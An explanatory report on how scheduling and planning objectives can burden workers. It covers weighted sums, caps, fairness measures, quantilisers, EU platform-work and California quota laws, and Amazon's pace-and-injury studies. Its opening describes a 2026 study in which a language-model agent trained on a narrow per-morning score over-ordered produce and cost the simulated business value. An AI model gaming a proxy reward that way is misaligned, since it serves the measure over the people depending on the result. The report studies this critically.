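A November 2026 study shows how training on a narrow measure can make an agent worse at its job. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built a simulated wholesaler of fruit and vegetables. For 90 days, a language model orders 18 to 20 perishable products, which the business sells to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers.

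The researchers first trained a model in one skill, reordering onions that had run out. They scored each morning's decision separately against a fixed buying rule. The scores rose reliably on the business used for training, but that business lost value over the full 90 days, and the improvement did not carry over to other businesses. The researchers don't state how much it lost.

They traced the problem to three connections that the score ignored. Suppliers set a minimum order for each truck, so the right amount of onions depends on what else is on board. Stock lasts for several days, so today's order affects tomorrow's waste and markdowns. All the products share the same cash, so money spent on onions isn't available when a restaurant's tomatoes run short. The score rewarded large orders of a single product, and in early prototypes the storage dock refused up to 306 cases of produce in a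 quarter.

A scheduling system that scored each shift or delivery separately would have the same weakness, because a worker's fatigue carries over from one shift to the next.

Bansal and colleagues then changed the reward. They restarted old runs from a morning between day 60 and day 85 and let the model continue each one four times to the end of the quarter. A continuation earned 1 if it made more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise. Profit accounts for waste, refusal fees and the future orders of customers the business has let down, so over-ordering no longer increases the reward.

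The test covered twelve quarters at a business the model hadn't seen. The average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495, but the standard error of that difference is $1,133, so the true effect could be zero. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three to one. The model also kept its commitments to customers more consistently, which created a new expense because it held too little stock. It spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases at about 2.5 times the wholesale price, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra.

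The researchers closely studied nine models without this training, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and all nine bought between 5% and 42% less than the fixed rule. In 107 of 136 cases, a model stocked less than 60% of what it had predicted it would need. The trained models' excessive orders came from the reward people had chosen, and nothing here suggests that language models over-order by nature.

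None of these tests measured harm to workers. The wholesaler's profit includes a fee for each refused delivery, but the simulation doesn't model the dock workers who would have to stay late to reload the truck.

### Quantilisers

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser* as a way to limit overshooting without listing every cost. It chooses at random from the best fraction $q$ of the actions that a planner people already trust might take. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) counts her work among several proposals to reduce risk by limiting how hard a system optimises.

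Suppose experienced human planners would choose the repair team's plans A to E with probabilities of 50%, 40%, 8%, 1.5% and 0.5%. Plans B to E allow the most same-day calls and together account for 50% of the probability, so they form the best half. Sampling only from that half doubles their probabilities, giving B 80%, C 16%, D 3% and E 1%. Sampling from a smaller top fraction puts more weight on the extreme plans.

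| What the system chooses from | Average share of calls answered the same day | Average weekly travel per engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the human planners might do | 86.6% | 6.6 hours |
| Their best 50% | 91.1% | 8.1 hours |
| Their best 10% | 95.7% | 12.7 hours |
| Their best 2% | 98.3% | 19.3 hours |
| Only the highest-scoring plan | 99% | 26 hours |

With $q = 0.5$, the team meets its 90% target on average, for an hour and a half more weekly travel than under the human planners. There is also a general guarantee. No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was, so for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

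$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{planner}}[c].$$

With $q = 0.5$, the expected cost can at most double. This limit holds for travel, training and costs that nobody has measured or thought of, which are the kind the omitted-attributes theorem applies to.

The main objection is that the result is only as safe as the planner it copies. If the planners were as hard on the engineers as the delivery station managers who gave riders far more orders than the system would, they might choose plan E half the time. The best half would then contain only plan E. Even if good planners choose E only for a special reason, such as a storm that has cut off a hospital's power, a copy that ignores the reason could impose E in an ordinary week. And because the choice is random, a company with 100 repair teams should expect one of them to get plan E for no reason other than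 chance.

A quantiliser can also become a ratchet if the company retrains it on its own past choices. After one round, plan B has a probability of 80%. Each later round samples from the best half of the previous round's choices, which lowers plan B's probability to 60%, then 20%, then zero. Plan E's probability doubles each time, from 1% to 2% to 4%, and by the eighth round every team gets it.

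## Ways to write workers' costs into a schedule, and where they fail

A quantiliser limits every cost, including costs nobody has listed, but only as well as the planners it copies do. An employer that can identify and quantify a cost has more direct ways to limit it. The fictitious repair team's five plans are enough to compare these methods.

### A price on every hour

A weighted sum subtracts a penalty for each hour of the engineers' time:

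$$\text{score}(x) = f(x) - w\,t(x) - v\,s(x).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the percentage of calls that engineers answer the same day under plan $x$, $t(x)$ is each engineer's weekly hours of travel, and $s(x)$ is their yearly hours of training. The manager chooses the weights $w$ and $v$.

| Plan | Same-day calls | Travel | Training | Score with w = 0.1, v = 0.01 | Score with w = 0.5, v = 0.05 | Score with w = 1, v = 0.1 |
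|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 5 | 10 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 76.0 |
| B | 90% | 7 | 16 | 89.1 | 85.7 | **81.4** |
| C | 95% | 11 | 30 | 93.6 | **88.0** | 81.0 |
| D | 98% | 17 | 60 | **95.7** | 86.5 | 75.0 |
| E | 99% | 26 | 110 | 95.3 | 80.5 | 62.0 |

The lowest weights pick D, the middle ones C and the highest B.

Each weight is an exchange rate. With $w = 0.1$, one percentage point is worth up to ten more hours of weekly travel for every engineer, a trade few managers would openly state. It is safer to choose the exchange rate first and derive the weights from it. If a manager would accept one more hour of weekly travel plus three more hours of yearly training for each point, the weights must satisfy $w + 3v = 1$, and every such pair selects C.

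Adjusting weights by feel is unreliable. If the manager doubles the lowest pair to 0.2 and 0.02, the solver still returns D and the engineers gain nothing. Timefold warns its customers that doubling the weight on overtime will not halve the overtime. It plans to let them name target values and have the software search for the weights.

A solver that uses a weighted sum also can't choose some sensible plans. Suppose, ignoring training, that the only choices are B, E and a compromise with 94% of calls and 17 hours of travel. The compromise beats B only if $w$ is below 0.4, and it beats E only if $w$ is above 0.56. No weight meets both conditions, so the solver never returns the compromise, even if the manager would prefer it.

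Commercial schedulers use the same arithmetic. ServiceNow's *Objectives and constraints used with Schedule Optimization* (2025), a guide to software that assigns tasks to field staff, lists a penalty for every hour of travel. The penalty is a soft constraint, with a suggested weight of 1 by default and 2 for more important goals.

A firm can also set a higher travel penalty for particular people. If an engineer with a penalty of 3 per hour lives an hour from a job, and a colleague with a penalty of 1 per hour lives two hours away, their total penalties are 3 and 2. The program sends the colleague, which adds an hour of travel. Another objective rewards each hour that a task finishes before its deadline, so a firm can build in overachievement by turning on a setting.

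### Limits, rankings and two-sided targets

With the cap method, the manager sets limits on the engineers' time and maximises calls within them:

$$\max f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad t(x) \le 8, \quad s(x) \le 20.$$

Only A and B satisfy both limits, and B answers more calls. The manager doesn't have to decide how many percentage points an hour is worth, but a plan that narrowly misses one limit fails however well it does on the other. A plan that answers 95% of calls with 8.1 hours of travel would fail, although most managers would accept six more minutes of travel a week to gain five percentage points.

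Planners can see the alternatives by solving the problem repeatedly with different limits. With a limit on travel alone, 26 hours gives E, 17 gives D, 11 gives C, 7 gives B, 5 gives A, and anything lower gives no plan at all. *A Predictive-Prescriptive Analytics Framework for Fair Computed Tomography Scheduling* (2026) describes this procedure for a hospital. One of its models minimises radiologists' excess workload while limiting how far patients' scan dates may fall from the days they prefer:

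$$\min \sum_{d}\sum_{r} (W_{rd} - \Xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{p} Z_p \le \varepsilon.$$

$W_{rd}$ is radiologist $r$'s workload on day $d$, $\Xi$ is the level above which work counts as excess, and $Z_p$ is patient $p$'s deviation from the preferred day. The researchers start with the loosest limit $\varepsilon$ and tighten it until no schedule can meet it, then stop because no schedule could meet a tighter one either. The model ignores fairness because it counts only totals, and they use it as a benchmark.

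A third method ranks the goals. The solver first minimises the shortfall below 90%, which leaves B, C, D and E tied as before, and then picks B, which has the least travel. However, the solver uses a lower goal only to break ties on the one above. A plan with 89.9% of calls and 5 hours of travel would lose to B, so each engineer would drive two more hours a week for a tenth of a percentage point.

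The manager could also penalise any distance from the target, in either direction:

$$\min |f(x) - 90|.$$

B scores 0 and wins. But if better routing produced a plan with 93% of calls at B's costs, that plan would score 3 and lose. Choosing B over it would give customers slower service and leave engineers' hours the same. Plans A and D tie at 8, even though A misses the target and D exceeds it. A two-sided target makes sense when exceeding the target is itself harmful, as when a factory has to store parts that are ready too early. For same-day calls, the harm comes from the travel and training, so penalising those directly is better.

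### Stepping back from the extreme

A weighted sum with a positive weight on every goal always returns a Pareto-efficient plan, because any plan that improved on it in one goal without being worse in another would have a better score. A two-sided target doesn't guarantee this, and neither does the cap method when two plans tie. If two plans within the limit both answered 90% of calls, one with 7 hours of travel and one with 8, the solver could return either. A very small penalty on travel would make it choose the 7-hour plan.

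When the last gain on a measure costs the most, as the repair team's step from D to E does, giving it up also recovers the most. Raghunathan, Bergman and colleagues (2018), in *Seamless Multimodal Transportation Scheduling*, found this pattern in simulations of commuters who take a train and then a shared shuttle. Their objective was

$$\alpha \times \text{total travel time} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{number of shuttle trips}.$$

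With $\alpha = 1$, the objective ignored the number of trips, and the average schedule used 928. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.9 reduced that average by 7.1%, to 862, while passengers' total travel time rose by only 1.0%. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.1 cut travel time by about 16% without adding any trips, because at $\alpha = 0$ a slow schedule scored the same as a quick one with equally few trips.

The researchers multiplied the number of trips by 100 to bring it to the same order of magnitude as travel time, so a weight of 0.9 would mean something different without that scaling. They also report the same travel time for $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, which may be a mistake.

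In *Adaptive large neighborhood search for a personnel task scheduling problem*, Gutjahr, Parragh and Tricoire (2023) studied schedules for staff who supervise matches at Sportradar, a company that provides betting odds. They gave each match a priority and added a penalty when the person supervising it had less skill than the match required. When they maximised priority alone, the schedules had an average priority score of 44,875, with a penalty of 483. When they also counted the penalty, it fell by 57% and the priority score fell by only 0.3%. Removing the rest of the penalty lowered the priority score by a further 1.6%, about seven times as much for each unit of penalty removed.

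### What a rule costs

An employer that objects to a limit on travel should be able to say what the limit costs. If $r^*$ is the best result without the rule and $r$ is the best result with it, the rule's relative price is

$$\frac{r^* - r}{r^*}.$$

Without limits, the repair team can answer 99% of calls the same day. If travel is limited to 8 hours and training to 20, it can answer 90%, which is 9.1% fewer calls. Limits of 17 hours of travel and 60 of training would reduce the number of calls answered the same day by only 1.0%.

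Manik and Raber (2026), in *Staff Scheduling for Demand-Responsive Services*, use this formula with a demanding baseline. Both work for MOIA, a ride-pooling company in Hamburg. Their "shift agnostic optimum" is the most rides the company could serve with the same total hours of work if it could place every hour wherever it liked, ignoring shifts altogether. They assume that each extra driver adds less than the one before. In their example, if customers request $d$ rides in an hour and $y$ drivers are working, the company serves

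$$d\left(1 - e^{-ay/d}\right)$$

rides, where $a$ sets how much a driver contributes. The optimum then places drivers in proportion to demand.

In an invented case with $a = 2$, a busy hour has 30 requests, a quiet hour has 10, and 20 hours of drivers' time can be divided between them. The optimal schedule has 15 drivers in the busy hour and 5 in the quiet one, and they serve about 25.3 rides. If every shift must last two hours, 10 drivers work both hours and serve about 23.2 rides, 8% fewer.

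But the optimal schedule requires at least 15 people to come to work, compared with 10 under the rule. If each has a 90-minute round trip, they spend 7.5 more hours commuting so that the company can serve two more rides. Manik and Raber's model includes a minimum break between shifts but no commuting. They conclude that, for a fixed total of working time, more drivers with shorter or fewer shifts are beneficial, which is true for the operator. An estimate of what the operator loses under a rule should also include what the rule saves the workers.

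A schedule can sometimes share out bad tasks with little extra staff. *The Fair Periodic Assignment Problem* (van Lieshout and van Rossum, 2025) studies tasks that repeat every week, such as train duties. If at most $L$ tasks overlap at any moment, $L$ workers can cover them all, but some may be stuck with the same bad tasks forever. The paper proves that requiring everybody to rotate through every task adds at most one worker. This increases the workforce by at most $1/L$, or 0.5% for a group of 200 and 50% for a group of two.

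The method builds the rota by repeatedly adding whichever remaining task starts soonest after the last one ends. If this needed more than $L + 1$ workers, some task would still be waiting after the rota had gone round the week $L$ times. On each of those passes, a different task must have been under way when the waiting task was due to start. Those $L$ tasks and the waiting one would all overlap, which contradicts the assumption that no more than $L$ tasks do. The proof treats workers as interchangeable, with the same skills and home depot. A fair rota can also still consist of unpleasant work.

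Fairness can also sharply reduce revenue. *Towards Equitable Rail Service Allocation Through Fairness-Oriented Timetabling in Liberalized Markets* (2025) divided track capacity among competing train companies, and revenue fell from 6,296 to as low as 2,854, a drop of 55%, when the objective rewarded equality. The parties were companies, not workers, but the result is a good reason to calculate the loss from fairness in each case instead of assuming it is small.

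### One engineer's 27 hours

Plan B's 7 hours of travel is an average. In a team of five, everyone could drive 7 hours a week, or four people could drive 2 hours each and the fifth 27. Both add up to 35 hours, so a weighted sum or a cap on total travel treats them as equal. The Dutch railway's depot limits had the same weakness.

The most direct protection is a limit on each person's hours, such as $t_i \le 8$ for every engineer $i$. This rules out the 27-hour week, but a split of 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3 hours satisfies the limit just as well as 7 hours for everyone.

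A solver can instead minimise the largest individual burden. *Design a Win-Win Strategy That Is Fair to Both Service Providers* (2024) does this for workers by minimising the share of time that the busiest one is occupied, and for customers by minimising the longest relative wait. If five engineers have 35 hours to share, this method gives each of them 7.

Minimising the largest workload can ignore everyone except the worst-off person. Matl, Hartl and Vidal (2016), in *Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing Problems*, point out that workloads of 20, 15, 10 and 5 hours score the same as 20, 10, 10 and 10. A ranked version breaks the tie by minimising the second-largest workload, then the third. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) combines that ranking with the total, using one parameter to set the balance between them. Even the ranked version rates 19, 19, 11 and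 1 as better than 20, 10, 10 and 10, because 19 is less than 20, although one person works one hour less while another works nine more.

Limits on spread, such as the gap between the longest and shortest working week, can backfire in the same way as the car factory's fairness score, by favouring a schedule that is worse for everyone. Matl and colleagues give an example with five delivery routes:

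| | Longest route | Shortest route | Gap | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 75.48 | 72.21 | 3.27 | 369.76 |
| Second plan | 81.90 | 79.79 | 2.11 | 405.72 |

A solver that minimises the gap would choose the second plan, although all five of its routes are longer and its total distance is 10% higher. The researchers solved 60 small problems and listed every plan that was Pareto-efficient for total distance and the gap. On average, 86% of those plans could be replaced by a shorter one in which no driver had further to go.

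A limit on spread is therefore safe only if something else keeps the burdens themselves down. Matl and colleagues describe an earlier system for lift maintenance technicians that minimised a weighted sum of travel cost, overtime and imbalance. Its designers also set upper and lower limits on each route's workload, because some weights had produced unacceptable differences from day to day. The upper limit protects the technicians, but a lower limit can force a solver to lengthen a route needlessly.

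Route lengths can be made more equal without adding much distance. In the 60 problems, the plan with the lowest total distance had a longest route about twice as long as its shortest. Among plans without needlessly long routes, the one with the next-lowest total reduced the gap between longest and shortest routes by around 40% and added around 2% to the total distance. These problems had only 14 customers each, so the figures may differ for a real fleet.

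All these measures also treat people as interchangeable. An hour's drive at six in the morning may be easy for one engineer and impossible for another who takes a child to school. Matl and colleagues note that when people's requirements differ, each person needs a separate target, and equal shares are no longer the best result.

### Costs that stay out of the formula

A penalty or a limit works only on a burden that somebody measures. A penalty or limit on travel hours treats an hour on an icy road at night the same as an hour on a motorway at noon. In a trial on three days of Sportradar's data, Gutjahr and colleagues' program scheduled 69% more matches than the company's own planners had. The share of time staff spent working rose only from 82% to 84%, partly because the program chose shorter matches. But the average number of sports in a shift rose from about 2.0 to 2.6. The model limits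 how much of a person's attention the matches take up at once, but it treats the variety of sports as a matter of service quality, not of strain on the person watching. Sportradar now uses the method regularly.

Errors in measurement do more harm in an optimised schedule than in an ordinary one. Laufer and colleagues describe an example from finance, where programs for choosing investments put too much money into those whose returns had been overestimated. The same can happen with routes. Suppose ten routes really take 60 minutes each, but the estimates range from 50 to 70. A solver that minimises travel picks the route estimated at 50, and the engineer arrives ten minutes late. Even if the estimates are right on average, those for the chosen routes tend to be too short. An employer can detect this by comparing planned and actual times for the routes the solver chose.

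A limit can turn into a norm, because the solver will use all of it if that improves the objective. The repair team's engineers drive 7 hours under a limit of 8, so the solver can use the spare hour to raise the number of same-day calls. Suppose new software makes two more plans possible, one with 92% same-day calls and 7.9 hours of travel, the other with 90% and 6 hours, both within the training limit. If the team maximises same-day calls with travel capped at 8 hours, it gets the first plan and the engineers' week grows longer, whereas minimising travel with at least 90% same-day calls gives the second plan and a shorter week. Both versions account for calls and travel, but every improvement goes towards whichever one is the objective. Laufer and colleagues make this point about city transport, where a private company may maximise profit subject to a required level of access, while a public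 agency may maximise access within a budget.

The burden can also move to people the model doesn't cover. If agency contractors took all the remote calls, the team might answer 99% of calls while its own engineers drove only 7 hours. The cap method would pick that plan, and so would the weighted sum with any of the weights in the table, because the formula counts only employees' travel. Something similar happened in the Greek model for assigning teachers, where a higher mileage rate shifted work to an hourly teacher. Attaching travel to the job instead of the employee would close this gap, because the hours would be counted no matter who drives. A setting in ServiceNow's guide can also hide travel by allowing staff to travel outside their working hours.

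### Who chooses the weights

Each engineer drives 17 hours a week if the manager sets $w$ at 0.1 and $v$ at 0.01, but 7 hours if the engineers set them at 1 and 0.1. The formula is the same, so the ten-hour difference comes entirely from who set the values. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a company board that may put dividends first when deciding how to use its earnings, but may spend more on pay if it includes union representatives.

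Expressing everything in money doesn't remove the choice. Timefold argues against it, saying that fairness and wellbeing are hard to price and that a firm would still have to adjust the prices after seeing their effects. A money value can also reflect the employer's viewpoint. In home care, for example, a formula based on the wage bill would set $w$ at zero for unpaid travel.

Most people can choose between two possible work weeks, but few can say what weight they would put on an hour of driving. Workers are therefore likely to have more influence if they compare finished plans, as the Dutch train crews did, than if they are asked to approve a weight.

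### Whether "optimal" justifies anything

Laufer and colleagues argue more broadly that a schedule is optimal only for the objective, options and constraints that people chose, and that calling it optimal can hide those choices. They add that any decision can be the solution to some optimisation problem if the person framing the problem narrows the options enough.

Each of the five plans is optimal under some objective. Plan A is optimal for a manager who minimises travel, B for one who ranks the goals, C and D for managers who weight the goals differently, and E for one who counts only calls. A manager who had already decided on D could look for weights that produce it and then truthfully tell the engineers that the computer had found the best plan, but this would not justify the choice.

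Defenders of explicit models reply that somebody makes these trade-offs anyway. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) argues that choosing a function to maximise makes designers consider how to balance equity against efficiency. A dispatcher who plans by hand also trades engineers' evenings for faster service, but the rate isn't written down. Once $w = 0.1$ is written down, an engineer can object that it counts ten hours of driving as equal to one percentage point.

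This is a good reply, but it depends on the engineers seeing the paper and having some power to change it. Delivery riders in China couldn't object to a formula that their platform treated as a trade secret. An explicit model also shows only the burdens that someone thought to include, so the critics are right that a tidy formula can make a decision look more complete than it is. They still call for organisations to document how they use optimisation so that outsiders can audit it, and they note that when people disagree about the goals, the right choice is sometimes not to use the tool. The two sides mostly agree that the trade-off should be visible, though the critics add that a visible trade-off can still be unfair.

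### Monitoring after launch

Most employers watch for results below target. To catch overachievement, they also need a threshold above the target that triggers a review. For the repair team, whose target is 90%, a review could begin whenever same-day calls average 93% or more over four weeks.

The averaging period matters because results vary by chance. If the team gets 200 calls a week and its true rate is 90%, the weekly figure has a standard deviation of

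$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points},$$

so it would reach 93% in roughly 8% of weeks for no particular reason. Over four weeks and 800 calls, the standard deviation is about 1.1 points, and false alarms become rare.

A review lets the team keep a good result that a two-sided target would reject. If the team reached 93% through better routing, with travel still at 7 hours, the manager would confirm this and keep the plan. If travel had risen to 10 hours, the manager would have to decide, preferably with the engineers, whether the three-point gain was worth the extra travel. The trigger should stay where it is unless both sides agree to move it, because raising it to match each new result would create another ratchet.

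Some burdens will grow without setting off the trigger, so the team also needs regular reports whatever its results. These should include contractors and give the highest individual figures for travel and training as well as the averages. For burdens nobody has thought to measure, the manager can look at indirect signs such as sick leave, resignations, requests to swap jobs and how often dispatchers override the schedule. The manager may learn more by asking the engineers how the schedule burdens them in ways the reports leave out, and can add their answers to the formula as new terms.

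Timefold's advice to rerun old data after changing a weight is useful here too. If a review finds that the schedule gained its extra points by burdening the engineers, the manager can raise $w$ or lower the travel limit, rerun the past month's calls, and show the team how many hours each of them would have driven.

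## Laws that limit what scheduling systems may do to workers

A legal limit, if enforced, is a hard constraint that an employer can't trade for faster service, whereas a manager who puts a weight on travel one month can lower it the next. Some limits, such as a minimum rest period between shifts, contain a number that a solver can use directly. Newer laws on platforms in the European Union and on warehouse quotas in the United States address the software more directly, but they rely mostly on duties to inform workers and on general standards, which are harder to turn into constraints.

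### What the EU requires of platforms

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that provide a service at least partly online at a customer's request, organise individuals' paid work as an essential part of it, and use automated systems to monitor or direct that work. Delivery and ride-hailing apps are clear examples. The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) warns that many other companies may also be covered. A home care agency that takes bookings through an app and uses software to assign visits might be one. The directive probably doesn't cover train crews and shop staff on ordinary contracts.

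| Duty | What a delivery platform has to do |
|---|---|
| Inform workers | Describe in writing the main parameters its software uses and their relative importance, by a rider's first working day and before any change that affects working conditions |
| Evaluate effects | Examine at least every two years, with workers' representatives, how automated decisions affect riders, and employ people with the authority to override them |
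| Provide human review | Explain automated decisions, answer requests for review in writing within two weeks, and have a person make any decision to suspend or close an account |
| Protect health | Assess the risks of accidents and stress, take preventive measures, and not put "undue pressure" on workers |
| Consult | Discuss the software with workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing it, and pay reasonable costs for their expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country |

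To meet the duty to explain, dispatch software has to record why it assigned an order to one rider and not another. A rider who suspected they were given a long trip across the city because of a low score could then ask whether that was the reason. The software must also let a manager override its decisions, and an override would be pointless if the next run reversed it.

The duties on health and consultation protect only people with an employment relationship, though self-employed riders still get the information, the human oversight and, in most cases, the review. The directive therefore makes employment easier to prove. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes the person is an employee, and the platform must prove otherwise.

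Some of the directive's privacy rules make it harder to measure the burdens on workers. A platform's automated systems may not process data on a worker's emotional state, infer their health, or collect data about them while they are neither working nor offering to work. A platform would probably break these rules if it used resilience scores from heart-rate sensors, as the car parts factory did, or tracked riders' journeys home to measure their travel burden. To limit fatigue, a platform would have to use less direct measures, such as hours worked and distance ridden.

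### Which countries have met the deadline

The directive binds governments, which had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. *EU* (2026), a statement by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, reports that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by late November. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had acknowledged that France would be late. The Legal 500 had reported on 27 October that no country had fully finished. The three countries may have finished between the two reports, or the reports may use different definitions of completion.

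Poland published a draft in August that would let its labour inspectorate reclassify riders as employees. Spain and Belgium already presumed that platform workers were employees, under laws from 2021 and 2023, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that the European Commission urged governments on the day of the deadline to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays with a directive on whistle-blowers. Until a country acts, its riders generally can't enforce the new duties against a private platform. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive.

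Ordinary employees have older and more general protections under EU law. Employers must assess health and safety risks, and must inform and consult workers' representatives. Under data protection law, a person can ask for human intervention in a serious decision that software makes alone. This rule may not apply if a manager approves the software's schedule. The Platform Work Directive closes this gap for platform work by also covering decisions that software only supports.

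### Warehouse quotas in California

California was the first American state to pass a law on warehouse quotas, as KQED (2021) reported. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 701* (2021) took effect in January 2022 and covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. A *quota* is a required speed or amount of work that a worker can face discipline for missing. Employers must describe each quota and the possible penalties in writing. They may not discipline anyone for missing a quota they haven't disclosed, or one that prevents workers from taking breaks, using the bathroom or following safety rules.

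A quota can break the law without mentioning breaks at all. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)* explains that a quota is also unlawful if workers who take their breaks and follow the safety rules would fail to meet it. As a constraint on the quota $Q$ for one shift, this is

$$Q \le r\,(H - b - s),$$

where $H$ is the length of the shift in paid hours, $b$ is the time for rest breaks and the bathroom, $s$ is the time that safety measures take, and $r$ is the number of packages a worker can safely handle per hour.

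In a hypothetical eight-hour shift, breaks and walks to the bathroom take half an hour, and fetching ladders or waiting for help with heavy boxes takes a quarter of an hour. At a safe pace of 200 packages an hour, the highest lawful quota is 200 × 7.25 = 1,450. Software that multiplied 200 by eight would set a quota of 1,600, and a worker who followed every rule would have to handle about 221 packages an hour to meet it.

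The law also counts time spent on safety as productive. A system that measures idle time by the gaps between scans must therefore be able to identify gaps spent on safety tasks, such as fetching a ladder.

Business groups argued that the law was unnecessary and would lead to more lawsuits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. By December 2024, four states had laws requiring warehouses to disclose quotas. A federal bill, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, would have banned dangerous quotas nationwide. Senator Markey's office (2024) reported that he introduced it in May 2024 and a bipartisan version that September.

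AB 701 doesn't say what $r$ is. That depends on how pace affects injuries, which Amazon has studied in its own warehouses.

### Amazon's studies of pace and injury

*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) describes these studies. The majority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labour and Pensions (HELP) Committee wrote the report under Senator Bernie Sanders, a longstanding critic of Amazon. They interviewed 135 people and received 285 documents from the company, but they acknowledge that important documents are missing, including the first proposals of the main study, Project Soteria.

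Amazon started Project Soteria in 2020, after its injury rate fell 40% below the 2019 level early in the pandemic. The team analysed 42 variables for about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. Amazon had temporarily stopped disciplining slow workers and given staff more time off, and the team concluded that both changes had reduced injuries. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first written warning about speed. Every 15 extra hours of flexible time off lowered the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

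The team asked Amazon to keep both policies. According to its August 2020 report, senior leaders instead wanted proposals that would lower injury rates without slowing the work or making deliveries late. The team then looked for the highest work rate that would not increase injuries. This is the cap method:

$$\max r \quad \text{subject to} \quad p(r, z) \le p_0,$$

where $r$ is now the number of items a worker picks per hour, $z$ stands for policies such as staffing and time off, $p$ is the likelihood of injury and $p_0$ is its existing level. The answer for one picking job was 341 items an hour, up from 282, if Amazon also filled every post, gave workers over 600% more unpaid time off and issued many more warnings.

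More time off and fuller staffing could have reduced injuries at the old pace. But the model was set to maximize speed within a limit on injuries, so its plan used the whole improvement to make people work faster. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

Another team, Project Elderwand, studied back injuries among pickers in robotic warehouses around 2021. It recommended at most 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 for each of the nine working hours. Pickers averaged 2,398 per shift, and some sites exceeded 3,000. Under the proposal, software would have enforced the limit for each worker by pausing their tasks. Amazon did not adopt the proposal.

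The team estimated that a limit of 1,940 picks would cut the risk of muscle and joint disorders by 19.1%. The limit would remove the same share of picks, 458 out of 2,398, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to the number of picks. But the same document also reports that every 100 extra picks raise the risk of injury by only 0.7% to 0.9%. On that basis, removing 458 picks would lower the risk by only about 3% to 4%, so the case for setting the limit at 1,940 is less precise than it appears.

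A trial of job rotation at a warehouse in Washington State produced more direct evidence. Pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on another job, and muscle and joint disorders fell by half. The average pace first dropped from 300 picks an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. A picker who made the average of 2,398 picks a shift would make about 1,800 under this rotation, which is below Elderwand's limit. The trial covered one site for about three months, so it needed repeating. Amazon has said publicly that it introduced some form of job rotation, but the committee could not establish whether this came from the trial.

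### Amazon's reply

Amazon called the Senate report selective and wrong on the facts. Its main argument is that injury rates fell as deliveries got faster, when they would have risen if speed caused injuries. Between 2019 and 2023, its recordable injury rate in the United States fell by 28%, and its rate of injuries that made workers miss at least a day of work fell by 75%. Amazon says faster delivery comes from storing goods closer to customers and removing steps, rather than from pushing people harder.

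The two sides also compare Amazon with different employers. The committee found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon compares its large warehouses with employers of more than 1,000 people, because those warehouses average 1,400 employees. For courier and express delivery, it reports an injury rate of 6.3 against an industry average of 9.7.

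Amazon describes Project Soteria as "analytically unsound" and says it never used the work. In 2022 Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to check the finding that faster work caused injuries in robotic warehouses. Core AI found no statistically significant causal link, and workers with higher work rates had fewer injuries. It suggested that some people are both slower and more likely to get hurt. A Core AI economist later testified that Soteria had not accounted for other factors that could explain its results.

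Amazon also won in court against Washington State, which had cited it for ergonomic hazards. After six weeks of testimony, a judge ruled that the state had not shown that the pace of work was hazardous. The decision was upheld on appeal, and the Senate staff wrote in December 2024 that the state planned to appeal again.

The company says its trial of Elderwand's forced breaks showed that they were ineffective. It points to other improvements, including adjustable workstations and software that directs workers to pick and stow items between mid-thigh and shoulder height. It reports that the software reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by 5% on average and on the shoulder by 7%. The software reduced this strain by changing where people worked, without limiting how much work they did.

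### Weighing the two accounts

The national trend shows that Amazon could deliver faster without more injuries overall, but not that a picker's pace is harmless. A package can arrive sooner because the warehouse is nearby, and better equipment can offset any increase in injuries from faster picking.

Core AI's comparison has a serious weakness, which the team acknowledges in its report. The team could not follow individuals over time, so it couldn't tell whether workers were injured because they were slow or had slowed down because of an injury. One worker told the Senate HELP Committee that he had picked 212 items an hour before a shoulder injury and 55 afterwards. In Core AI's data, someone like him would look like a slow worker with an injury. The team also had no data on the rates Amazon expected, which matter most for a law on quotas.

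Soteria's evidence is uncertain too, because so much else changed when the pandemic began. Elderwand's trial also could not show whether fewer picks would protect people's backs. The project team said the trial was too small to measure any effect on injuries, and an Amazon witness testified that the software had failed to enforce the limit on picks.

Soteria had proposed a better test, in which robots in some warehouses would wait 10 to 15 seconds before bringing a worker the next shelf. Amazon cancelled the test on Core AI's advice. Amazon did approve a trial of more frequent safety meetings for new staff, and concluded that the meetings reduced muscle and joint injuries.

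### When a fine becomes a price

A legal limit works like a soft constraint if breaking it costs an employer less than obeying it. The maximum federal fine for a serious safety violation was just over $16,000 in 2024. Senate staff counted more than 50 violations in citations issued to Amazon over two years, with proposed fines totaling less than $300,000, an average of under $6,000 per violation. An employer with billions in profit could treat fines of that size as a small cost to weigh against its other goals.

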